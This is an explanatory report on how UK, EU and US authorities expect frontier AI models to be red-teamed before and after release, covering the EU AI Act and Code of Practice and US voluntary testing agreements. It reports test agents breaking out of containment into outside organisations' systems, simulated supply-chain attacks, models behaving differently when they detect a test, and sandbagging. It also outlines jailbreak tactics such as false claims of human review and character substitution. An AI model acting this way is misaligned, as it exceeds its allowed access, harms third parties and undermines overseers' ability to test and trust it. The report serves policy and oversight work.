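# What the UK, EU and US governments expect of red teaming before advanced AI models are released

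## What red teaming tests, and what counts as a government standard

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system as an adversary would, to find its failures before others do. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red" force plays the enemy, and computer-security specialists later borrowed it for staged break-ins. A red team testing an AI model tries to get harmful help from it, break its safeguards, or catch it misbehaving. Safeguards are measures that stop a deployed model from giving harmful help: training it to refuse, filtering what users type and what the model returns, and monitoring user accounts.

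Governments focus mainly on frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability available. In the UK, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a team of researchers inside government, tests these models. In the US, CAISI, a centre within the standards agency NIST, does this work. In the EU, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. All three face the difficulty that red teaming can prove a model has a flaw, but a red team that finds none has shown only that its own effort didn't uncover one. Attackers also keep gaining skill, time and automated tools.

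Government documents define red teaming in different ways. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) treats it as an alternative to model evaluation. Evaluations such as benchmarks produce numbers that others can reproduce, while a red team takes an adversary's point of view to learn how to compromise or misuse the system. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, uses the term only for attacks on safeguards. It lists tests of what a model can do and how it tends to behave separately. A developer who reports having "red-teamed" a model may therefore have answered only one of the questions that a government cares about.

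### Three tests of one model

Suppose a developer has trained a model that writes software and can work as an agent, using tools and taking many steps without a person directing each one. The developer plans to sell access to it over the internet. Officials worry that criminals could use the model to break into company networks.

A **capability** test measures what harm the model could enable with its safeguards off. The testers build an imitation company network, give the model hacking tools and a foothold on one machine, and have it try to steal a file from a protected server. They need a version of the model without safety training or filters, which the UK government recommended in 2023 that developers give outside testers, because it shows what users could do if they got round the safeguards. If the model stole the file in three attempts out of ten, the test would clearly show danger,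 but a result of none out of ten would be harder to interpret, since the model might lack the skill or the testers might have given it clumsy instructions, poor tools or too little computing time. Trying to bring out everything a model can do is called elicitation, and the Network warned that weak elicitation can miss abilities that a model has but does not display under default settings. Such tests are already routine. In spring 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step cyber-attacks from start to finish.

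A **robustness** test measures whether the safeguards hold under attack, so the testers switch to the version that customers would get. They ask it for help with the same intrusion, and it refuses. They then reword the request, split it into harmless-looking pieces, pose as a security firm, or use a program to try thousands of variants. An input that gets the forbidden help is called a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak works on nearly all harmful requests in a domain, which makes it far more useful to a criminal, who needs to find it only once. The testers record how long the jailbreak took to find, whether the answers were as useful as those from the unguarded version, and whether account monitoring would have locked the attacker out before they succeeded.

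A robustness result means little without an attacker model, which is a stated assumption about the attacker's skill, time, money, tools and access. If two people try for a week to break a model's safeguards and fail, the test shows only that the safeguards held against two people for a week. A larger team or better software might still succeed. The software is improving. In February 2026, AISI published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Manual tests that found no jailbreak before then would be worth repeating.

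A **behaviour** test measures whether a model acts against instructions. The testers give the model an ordinary job, repairing a faulty program on the imitation network, and tell it to stay off a neighbouring server. They leave a password for that server where the model will find it, and they set up the job so that using the server is the quickest way to finish. The model fails if it enters the server, even though it was never given a harmful request to refuse. The UK government classed such failures under "controllability", by which it meant tendencies to use capabilities in ways that neither users nor developers want.

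In behaviour tests, a model may pick up signs that it is being tested and act differently from how it would in real use, so the Network suggests scanning transcripts for remarks by the model that it may be in a test. The results have also changed quickly. In December 2025, when AISI's first trends report came out, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stated that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. By September 2026, AISI had reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

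The results are related, but none can replace another. If the hypothetical model had shown no skill at intrusion, a jailbreak would release little of value, and a light robustness test might be enough. Because the model does have that skill, the developer has to rely on the safeguards to prevent misuse, and any tendency to access forbidden servers is also more dangerous. The remedies differ too. Stricter filters and customer identity checks help against criminals, but they do not stop an agent from misusing a password while working for an honest customer. To address that, the developer needs to train the model further or put tighter limits on what the agent can access.

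### Before release, after release, and with open weights

Before release, a developer can still respond to a bad result on the intrusion test by postponing the launch, adding safeguards, or admitting only customers it has vetted. But the public hasn't used the model yet, and the UK government has observed that people often discover a model's abilities and limits only after millions have used it and other companies have built it into their products. A red team has a deadline and a fixed staff, whereas after launch anyone with an account can test the model for as long as they like.

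Testing after release therefore has a different purpose, which is to catch what the earlier tests missed and what has changed since. The UK paper recommended repeating evaluations at regular intervals, and especially after a major update. If the results are bad, it said, a developer can still improve the safeguards, tighten security, temporarily restrict access or roll the release back. It also said testing should start before training begins, with tests on predecessor models to see how dangerous abilities grow with size.

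A developer can roll back a release only while it controls the model. If it publishes the weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, anyone can download, run and alter a copy, and nobody can recall those copies. In the example, publication would immediately remove the filters and the account monitoring, because both run on the developer's own computers. Only the safeguards built into the weights would remain, and an attacker can target those with fine-tuning, a short round of further training that can remove refusals or add new skills. In October 2026 AISI published a study of one built-in safeguard, the removal of dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models. The study found the method effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. The capability result therefore largely determines how dangerous it would be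 to release an open-weight model. The UK government also recognised that open models bring significant benefits to researchers, including safety researchers, and that these benefits may outweigh the risk in some cases.

Open weights also limit what testing closed models can achieve. In July 2026 AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If it stays around its current size, good safeguards on a closed model delay access to a given level of hacking skill by about half a year, until a comparable model is free to download. Western governments don't necessarily see such models before release. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and NIST lists CAISI's assessment as coming later. An assessment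 that late can help defenders prepare but can't affect the release.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Red teaming became government policy within about a week in autumn 2023. On 27 October the UK published *Emerging processes*, a list of nine practices for frontier developers, including model evaluation and red teaming. The same day, the companies released their own policies at the Technology Secretary's request, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. *Emerging processes* specified that outside testers should have sufficient time and be able to fine-tune the model and see the whole deployed system. It described its practices as a "potential menu" for a handful of companies, none of which had to follow them.

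Three days later President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It defined AI red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the developer. Those flaws included discriminatory output, unforeseen behaviour and misuse, so the definition covered all three kinds of test. The order also required developers of the most powerful models to report their red-team results to the federal government, and directed NIST to write guidelines for the testing.

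The UK then hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. According to AISI, 28 countries signed a declaration on AI safety, and a smaller group of 11 countries agreed with the leading developers to collaborate on safety evaluations. In the testing statement, published by the UK government, the governments planned to share results where they safely could, work towards shared methods, and develop shared standards "in due course". The UK and the US each founded an AI Safety Institute that month. At the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which they promised to publish policies on handling severe risks and affirmed that they would carry out internal and external red teaming. Four more companies joined later. Twelve had published a policy by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety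 Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting duty. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which now governs frontier models in the US, does not require companies to share information about their latest models, as Axios reported in *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

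Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names over the same period. The UK's became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the American one as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in autumn 2026, after the federal government had adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI in general. Some experts call that usage more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026). Most of the center's published evaluations carry the CAISI name. Its remit, as described on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* page, concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical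 weapons, a much narrower range than the flaws that Executive Order 14110 had covered.

### How much force an expectation carries

The government expectations loosely called "standards" for red teaming take several forms, which the table ranks from most to least binding.

| Form | Whom it reaches | If a developer ignores it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Every developer within its scope | An enforcer can impose penalties | The EU's AI Act |
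| Code of practice | Developers who sign | The developer must show in another way that it meets the law | The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models |
| Formal technical standard | Anyone who adopts it | Nothing, unless a law or contract refers to it | A test method adopted by a body such as ISO |
| Official guidance | All developers, as advice | No legal consequence | The UK's *Emerging processes* |
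| Agreement with a developer | The developer that signs | The government's testers may lose their access | AISI's and CAISI's voluntary testing arrangements |
| Published best practice | Whoever finds it useful | Nothing | The Network's 2026 document |

The order follows formal reach, but practical effect can be the reverse. Guidance for the whole industry may change nothing, while a voluntary agreement with a single company can give government testers access to an unreleased model. Such a test still doesn't certify the model as safe. In *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, AISI insisted that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses the safety of a particular model.

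A formal technical standard would do the most to make results comparable. Experts draft it, a recognised standards body adopts it after review, and the text has to be exact enough for two laboratories to run the same test and for an auditor to check that they did. Most of what governments have produced on red teaming is not yet a formal standard. In January 2026 NIST still counted AI testing methods and metrics among the subjects that urgently needed standards. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced a draft on automated benchmarks, says that consistent evaluation practices "are only beginning to emerge". Adoption of the finished text will be voluntary.

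Two further drafts from November 2026 come closer to red teaming. One is a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, which NIST (2026) intends as a common vocabulary for later standards. It is open for comment until 18 December. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026) announces the other, which covers how to measure uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using a model. Comments on that draft close on 22 February 2027. The shared standards that governments promised at Bletchley are no further along. The Network completed its first best practice document in July 2026, and it covers automated tests, mostly of capability, in which software grades the answers. Its scope excludes attacks on safeguards, tests of behaviour and studies of uplift.

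## The EU position: a legal duty to attack the model and document the results

Of the three governments, only the EU legally requires developers to red-team the most capable models. Under the AI Act, a developer that wants to offer one of the riskiest models in Europe must attack it, record the results and give the record to a regulator, which can also run its own tests. One argument for a legal duty is that the developer knows how its model behaved under attack, while the people a failure would hurt, such as the patients of a hospital that criminals hacked with the model's help, cannot find out. Another is that a company that has only promised to test can test less when a competitor moves faster.

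The Act calls this danger systemic risk. *Article 55*, the Future of Life Institute's annotated online copy of the provision, defines it as a risk specific to the abilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Such a risk has a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and it can spread "at scale across the value chain". This spread helps explain why the EU regulates the model as well as the products that companies build on it. If a thousand companies build on one model, a universal jailbreak may work in many of their products, and only the developer can fix the cause.

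The Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended text. A developer in San Francisco or Hangzhou must therefore produce the same evidence as one in Paris.

### Which models come under the duty

Under Article 51, the duty applies to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Nobody can measure that reliably before testing, so a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.

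Engineers commonly estimate that total by multiplying the number of parameters (weights) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Doubling both the parameters and the data quadruples the total to 2.4 × 10²⁵, which is above it. The rule is attractive because a developer can do this sum before training starts and know in advance whether the duty will apply.

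A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office.

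The computing power used to train a model is a rough measure of its danger. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's code on safety and security expected 5 to 15 companies to fall under the duty, but they warned in a statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute that the threshold may become outdated. Better training methods let a later model reach the same ability with fewer operations. A model can also gain ability by computing for longer when it answers, which adds nothing to the training total. The Commission can change the threshold or designate such models individually, but it must identify them first.

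The duty took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply, according to EUbusiness. The Commission could not enforce the duty until 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes that first year as time for developers to work with the AI Office.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act that came into force in July 2026, did not change this timetable. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category, to December 2027 and August 2028, as 高 (2026) explained in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese outlet Yicai. Enforcement of the duties for systemic-risk models still began on 2 August. The Commission wrote its detailed rules for evaluating models after the EU had adopted the Omnibus, and those rules are based on the same articles of the Act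 as before.

### Article 55, the Code and the missing standards

Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols" and tools that keep up with the state of the art. As part of this, they must attack the model as an adversary would and keep a record of the tests. The testing must aim to identify and mitigate systemic risks. The article also requires developers to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It doesn't specify how many people should attack the model, for how long, or what result would be good enough.

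The rest of Article 55 sets out how a developer can show that it has complied. Following a European harmonised standard would create a presumption of conformity, meaning the regulator would have to assume that the developer complied with the obligations the standard covers. Until such a standard exists, a developer can rely on an approved code of practice. A developer that uses neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance for the Commission to assess.

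No harmonised standard for this testing has yet replaced the Code. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have concentrated on high-risk systems, and their delays in that work were a main reason for the Omnibus postponement. In December 2026, Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* described the options as signing the Code or satisfying its three chapters in another way. The "standardised protocols" in Article 55 are therefore mostly whatever developers and the AI Office can agree is the state of the art.

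The Code's Safety and Security chapter is the closest the EU has to a manual. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting, and the Commission released it in July 2025. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called it "the clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. However, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act, so signing it gives a developer less legal protection than following a harmonised standard would.

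OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Cohere and Mistral AI signed the Code, according to the Commission's list as quoted by AI for Less Suffering, an online collection of source documents. Anthropic and Amazon also signed. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which is the one relevant to red teaming. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the list the Commission published the following month. Developers that did not sign that chapter must still comply with Article 55 if they offer a systemic-risk model in the EU, but they have to demonstrate their compliance to the Commission in another way.

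### What the developer has to test

Signatories must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; help with large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks; harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. They must also look for further risks, such as those to privacy, critical infrastructure or democratic processes. These risks go far beyond misuse by criminals, and assessing them involves all three kinds of test, because the Code requires developers to evaluate a model's "propensities", its tendencies to behave in certain ways, as well as its capabilities.

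The Code mixes requirements with suggestions, often in the same sentence. The table separates them for the provisions most relevant to red teaming.

| Subject | Required | Only an example or indication |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | "At least state-of-the-art" evaluations suited to the risk, with some open-ended testing | Red teaming, benchmarks, simulations, studies of human uplift |
| Elicitation | Effort that at least matches likely misusers and the expected use of the model | Fine-tuning, better prompts and tools, more computing time |
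| Safeguards | Tests of how well they work, including "under adversarial pressure" | Jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks |
| Rigour | Results that are accurate, reproducible and informative about real use | Larger samples, repeated runs, peer review |
| Evaluators | Technical skill combined with knowledge of the risk | A doctorate, a published test method or three years of relevant work |
| Time | Enough to design, debug, run and analyse the tests | At least 20 business days for most risks and methods |

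A developer can't skip red teaming, even though the Code lists it as an example method. The Code separately requires tests of safeguards under attack, and its glossary defines the items that follow "including" as a minimum. Article 55 also requires adversarial testing in any case. The developer can choose the kind of attack, which for an open-weight model would mainly be fine-tuning.

The more a developer relies on safeguards to justify releasing a model, the more thoroughly it must attack them. If the developer of the hypothetical model that can break into company networks justifies the launch by pointing to the model's refusals and filters, it needs to test those safeguards with corresponding breadth and depth. The developer must also consider how likely the safeguards are to become less effective, which is the part of the Code that most directly addresses the fact that attackers improve.

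#### Matching the attacker

The provision on elicitation comes closest to specifying how hard testers must try. Developers must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the risk scenario under study. If the scenario for the network-intrusion model features a lone amateur attacking a small firm, the testers would need the prompts, tools and computing time that an amateur could get. A scenario featuring an organised criminal group would call for custom software, many parallel attempts, and perhaps fine-tuning. The Commission's Code requires "appropriate" scenarios but leaves the developer to write them, so in practice the developer decides which attacker's capabilities the testers must match.

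The Code is much more exact about theft. Developers must protect unreleased weights against a group roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major infrastructure for cyber-attacks already in place, but no existing access to the target. The Code has no equivalent description of the people who might jailbreak a model, so regulators have no similar standard for judging whether a company's safeguards would stop them.

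The Code's glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, beyond what developers generally accept as best practice. The duty therefore becomes more demanding as techniques improve, even if the text stays the same. After AISI published its automated jailbreaking method in February 2026, a developer whose testers still only typed prompts by hand would have struggled to meet the definition. But the phrase governs the technique more clearly than the amount of effort. A red team can run the newest automated attack for an hour or for a month, and the Code specifies only that time and computing budgets be adequate.

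The Code also requires testers to minimise the risk of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms during a test, and to test the model with tools like those it will have in real use. Some companies already report parts of this work. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* compared developers' published practice with the Code. It noted that Anthropic had reported flexible limits on the amount of text Claude Sonnet 4.5 could process in cyber tests, and results from some weapons-related tests that gave the model five attempts at each task.

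#### Deciding whether the result is good enough

For each of the four specified risks, the developer defines measurable tiers of capability in advance, including at least one the model has not yet reached, and explains which safeguards each tier would require. It then uses these tiers to judge whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case testing missed some of the model's capabilities or somebody gets round the safeguards. The Code doesn't set the size of the margin.

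If the developer finds the risk unacceptable, it must not proceed as planned. It must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, strengthen the safeguards and assess the risk again. The EU system therefore sets out in advance what a developer must do after a bad red-team result, although the developer decides what counts as bad.

### Outside evaluators and the report to the AI Office

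Signatories must also bring in independent external evaluators, who must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and must be free to reach their own conclusions. The company has to give them adequate access, information, time and other resources. As appropriate, this includes access to the model's internal workings and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and the model's outputs without permission, which makes it harder for the company to learn the tests and train the next model to pass them.

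Under one of two exceptions, a developer can do without outsiders if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already gone through the process or was on the market before the Code's publication. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and must raise no materially different risk scenario. A new frontier model would rarely meet those conditions, because developers release frontier models when the models can do more than earlier ones.

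The other exception applies when a developer searches early but can't appoint a qualified evaluator. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. The developer must then account for the missing outside evidence when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and explain to the AI Office why it had no outside evaluator. This exception could apply to the most dangerous models, because few people have both the expertise and the security arrangements to test, for instance, whether a model can help with biological weapons, and several developers may want them in the same month.

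Outside testing continues after release, so other people can find problems that a red team missed under deadline. Developers have to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe. Developers also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally may not delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days.

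The results go into the Model Report, which must justify the decision to release the model and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. The report must also include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, an account of how the testers elicited the model's abilities, a comparison of the risks with safeguards on and with the model fully elicited, and any available reports from outside evaluators. Each relevant evaluation must come with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. By reading raw samples, officials can notice problems that don't show up in a summary score, such as a model that kept failing because a tool was broken.

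The AI Office should receive the report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The developer doesn't have to wait for the Office to read it before releasing the model. If the Office believes a developer is acting in good faith, the developer may send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided that it sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. The Code requires developers to publish only a summary, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

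A developer must update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions. It must also update the report when something materially undermines the case for release, such as a serious incident or a marked improvement in evaluation methods. A new attack technique can therefore require the developer to revisit the case for releasing a model that is already in use.

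### What the AI Office can do

Four articles of the Act set out the Commission's powers. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information, acting through the AI Office. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself if that information is insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. Article 93 allows it to require safeguards and to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 101 provides for fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The percentage sets the ceiling once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

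The European Commission's power to evaluate models matters most for red teaming, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) makes that power broad. The Commission can ask for the source code, the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and the ability to modify the system's state during a test. It can also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. Developers may not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can require them to switch off logging that would show what its testers are doing, which prevents them from quietly patching the weaknesses being tested.

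The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It must consider their contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months when judging their independence. This requirement may rule out people whose experience comes from testing for developers. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

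It also lets the Commission act before opening formal proceedings. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and initial evidence that a developer has broken the Act, the Commission can order interim measures, including preventing a model from reaching the market. Before it imposes a fine, it has to share its preliminary findings and give the developer at least 21 days to answer.

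### What it has done since August 2026

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions about Article 55 for developers of systemic-risk models, Mätzler reported. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that more than 30 companies received requests and described them as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. The requests dealt mostly with safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said some developers had not received one because they had already been in close dialogue with the Commission, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

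The requests followed incidents in which AI agents undergoing tests got into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

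In October Virkkunen said that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had judged insufficient. On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission. On 16 November the AI Office updated the Act's Advisory Forum on its enforcement work, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The public steps up to early December were requests, meetings and warnings, and the EU had announced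 no fine or order to withdraw a model.

The investigation may depend on whether the Act covers what happens during testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Constantin reported that some lawyers argue this exemption covers the incidents. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) also reports that legal experts question how far the powers extend. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to a planned trial, so it poorly describes an agent that breaks out of a closed environment.

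The Code supports the opposite reading for companies that signed it, because they agreed to manage risk across the model's whole life, including development before release. They also agreed to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. It would be odd for a law about systemic risk to make a developer document its red teaming at release without requiring it to tell the regulator when the red teaming goes wrong. Still, the wording of the exemption gives the companies a serious argument.

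Staff numbers limit what the Office can do with its powers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July 2026 (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). Earlier in the year, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe). At the end of July, Fortune (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. The Office can also draw on the Scientific Panel's 60 experts and on its lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Even so, running its own red team against each major release would take most of the unit's time.

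### Developers choose and grade their own tests

Critics can point out that this system leaves many decisions to the company. The developer writes the risk scenarios, which define the attacker its testers have to match. It chooses the tests, defines the tiers, sets the safety margin and decides whether the model passes. It also selects the outside evaluators, or explains why it found none. A company that wants to launch on time can make a series of defensible choices that each reduce the testing a little. It can also base its paperwork on METR's sample framework for complying with the Code, which is in the public domain. The sample helps small companies get started, but the AI Office can learn little from well-drafted paperwork about how hard anyone attacked the model.

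Defenders reply that a list of tests set in law would be worse, because developers would train their models to pass them and the list would be out of date within months. The people who built a model usually know best where it might fail, so the Act makes them test it first and then has others check their work. A developer has to disclose its assumptions and raw samples, outsiders test the model before and after release, and the AI Office can repeat an evaluation with the same access as an employee. A company that tested against an implausibly weak attacker would have to defend that choice in writing to an authority that can fine it.

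The reply is convincing about the design of the system, but it depends on checks that the AI Office has barely begun to use. Independent attacks on the model are needed to find what the developer missed, because a request for information reveals only what the developer did. The Office could also narrow the developer's discretion without new legislation by issuing further guidance, which the chairs who led the drafting recommended. Setting a minimum attacker for jailbreak tests, like the ten-person, €1 million group that the Code already uses for theft, would give both sides a definite standard to debate.

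## The US position: voluntary testing centred on national security

No federal law requires developers to test a frontier model or show it to the government before releasing it in the US. Instead, the federal government asks for early access, and five leading American developers have agreed to give it. Officials then look mainly for national security risks, especially hacking. A few states have gone further. California, for example, requires large developers to publish how they test their models.

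The federal case starts from the harm caused by delay. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), credits American leadership in AI to the industry's talent and to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Under a licensing system, a company with a finished model would have to wait for an official's approval. Officials would be blamed much more for approving a model that later did harm than for holding back one that would have done good, so the waits would tend to grow.

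Delays may also do more harm in AI than in most industries. If closed models lead open Chinese ones by only the four to seven months that AISI measured on cyber tasks, an American company that waited 30 days for a licence would lose between a seventh and a quarter of its lead, and one that waited 90 days would lose between three-sevenths and three-quarters.

The other argument for government testing is that the state knows things developers don't. Intelligence agencies know which techniques foreign hackers use and which American systems are weak, and weapons laboratories know which steps in building a weapon are hard. Much of that knowledge is classified, so the government can't share it with a company's red team or put it in a public standard. It therefore makes sense for the developer to bring the model to people who already have clearance. A tester without this expertise might dismiss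 a model's answer about weapon design as vague when a specialist would recognise the missing step.

Supporters can also argue that companies are likely to be more open with a partner than with a regulator that can fine them. The administration has kept this approach even after a summer of AI security incidents. On 29 September the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

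The risk of delay is a strong argument against licensing but a weaker one against a legal duty to test. The EU has such a duty, yet a developer there can release its model without waiting for the AI Office to read the report. The need for classified knowledge isn't a decisive argument against a legal duty either, because a law could require developers to submit to classified tests. The main benefits of the voluntary system are goodwill and speed, and in exchange the government accepts that a company may decline testing.

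### What the agreements give CAISI

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements with the body that later became CAISI. Each promised access to its major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing or include every frontier developer. MeriTalk reported that CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

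On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that the agreements let the government evaluate models before public release, reassess them afterwards, and carry out related research. CAISI is also the industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. The announcement does not set a minimum testing time or specify what follows from a bad result. It refers to "voluntary product improvements", so the developer decides what to do with the findings.

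SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) describes an early example of those improvements. In work between Anthropic and the centre, testers got past a model's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed the request, or by substituting characters in the text. Anthropic then fixed both weaknesses. An amateur might stumble on these fairly simple tricks, so it is useful to find them before criminals do. The example is weaker evidence of how the safeguards would have fared against a well-funded group with automated tools.

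Developers frequently send CAISI models with their safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals don't hide dangerous capabilities. CAISI also needs the version customers will use, ideally with the filters and account monitoring switched on, to find out how hard it is to jailbreak.

The agreements also allow testing in classified environments (computers and rooms cleared for secret material). Specialists from across government can take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that CAISI convenes on AI and national security. A nuclear weapons expert, for example, can judge a model's answers against information that CAISI's own staff may never see. Keeping the test questions secret also keeps them out of later models' training data.

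By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. That is a respectable number for a small office, but it is hard to interpret because NIST did not break it down by model or type of test, or say how many hours the evaluations took. Forty short benchmark runs would reveal much less than ten long attempts to break a model's safeguards.

The five signatories include most of the best-known American developers but not Meta, although SecureWorld wrote that every major US frontier lab now took part. Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, reported that on 24 June the White House was still calling on Meta to submit its models for review. Meta has released open-weight models in the past, and testing before release matters most for developers that do this, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

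### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

CAISI's agreements cover several kinds of danger and are made separately with each company. Executive Order 14409 adds a second channel that covers only hacking and is run largely by the security agencies. According to SecureWorld, *The New York Times* reported in early May that administration officials were considering a compulsory review before release because of the hacking skill of Anthropic's Mythos model. An earlier draft of the order gave the government 90 days of access, but the version President Trump signed on 2 June provides for a voluntary review and at most 30 days of access.

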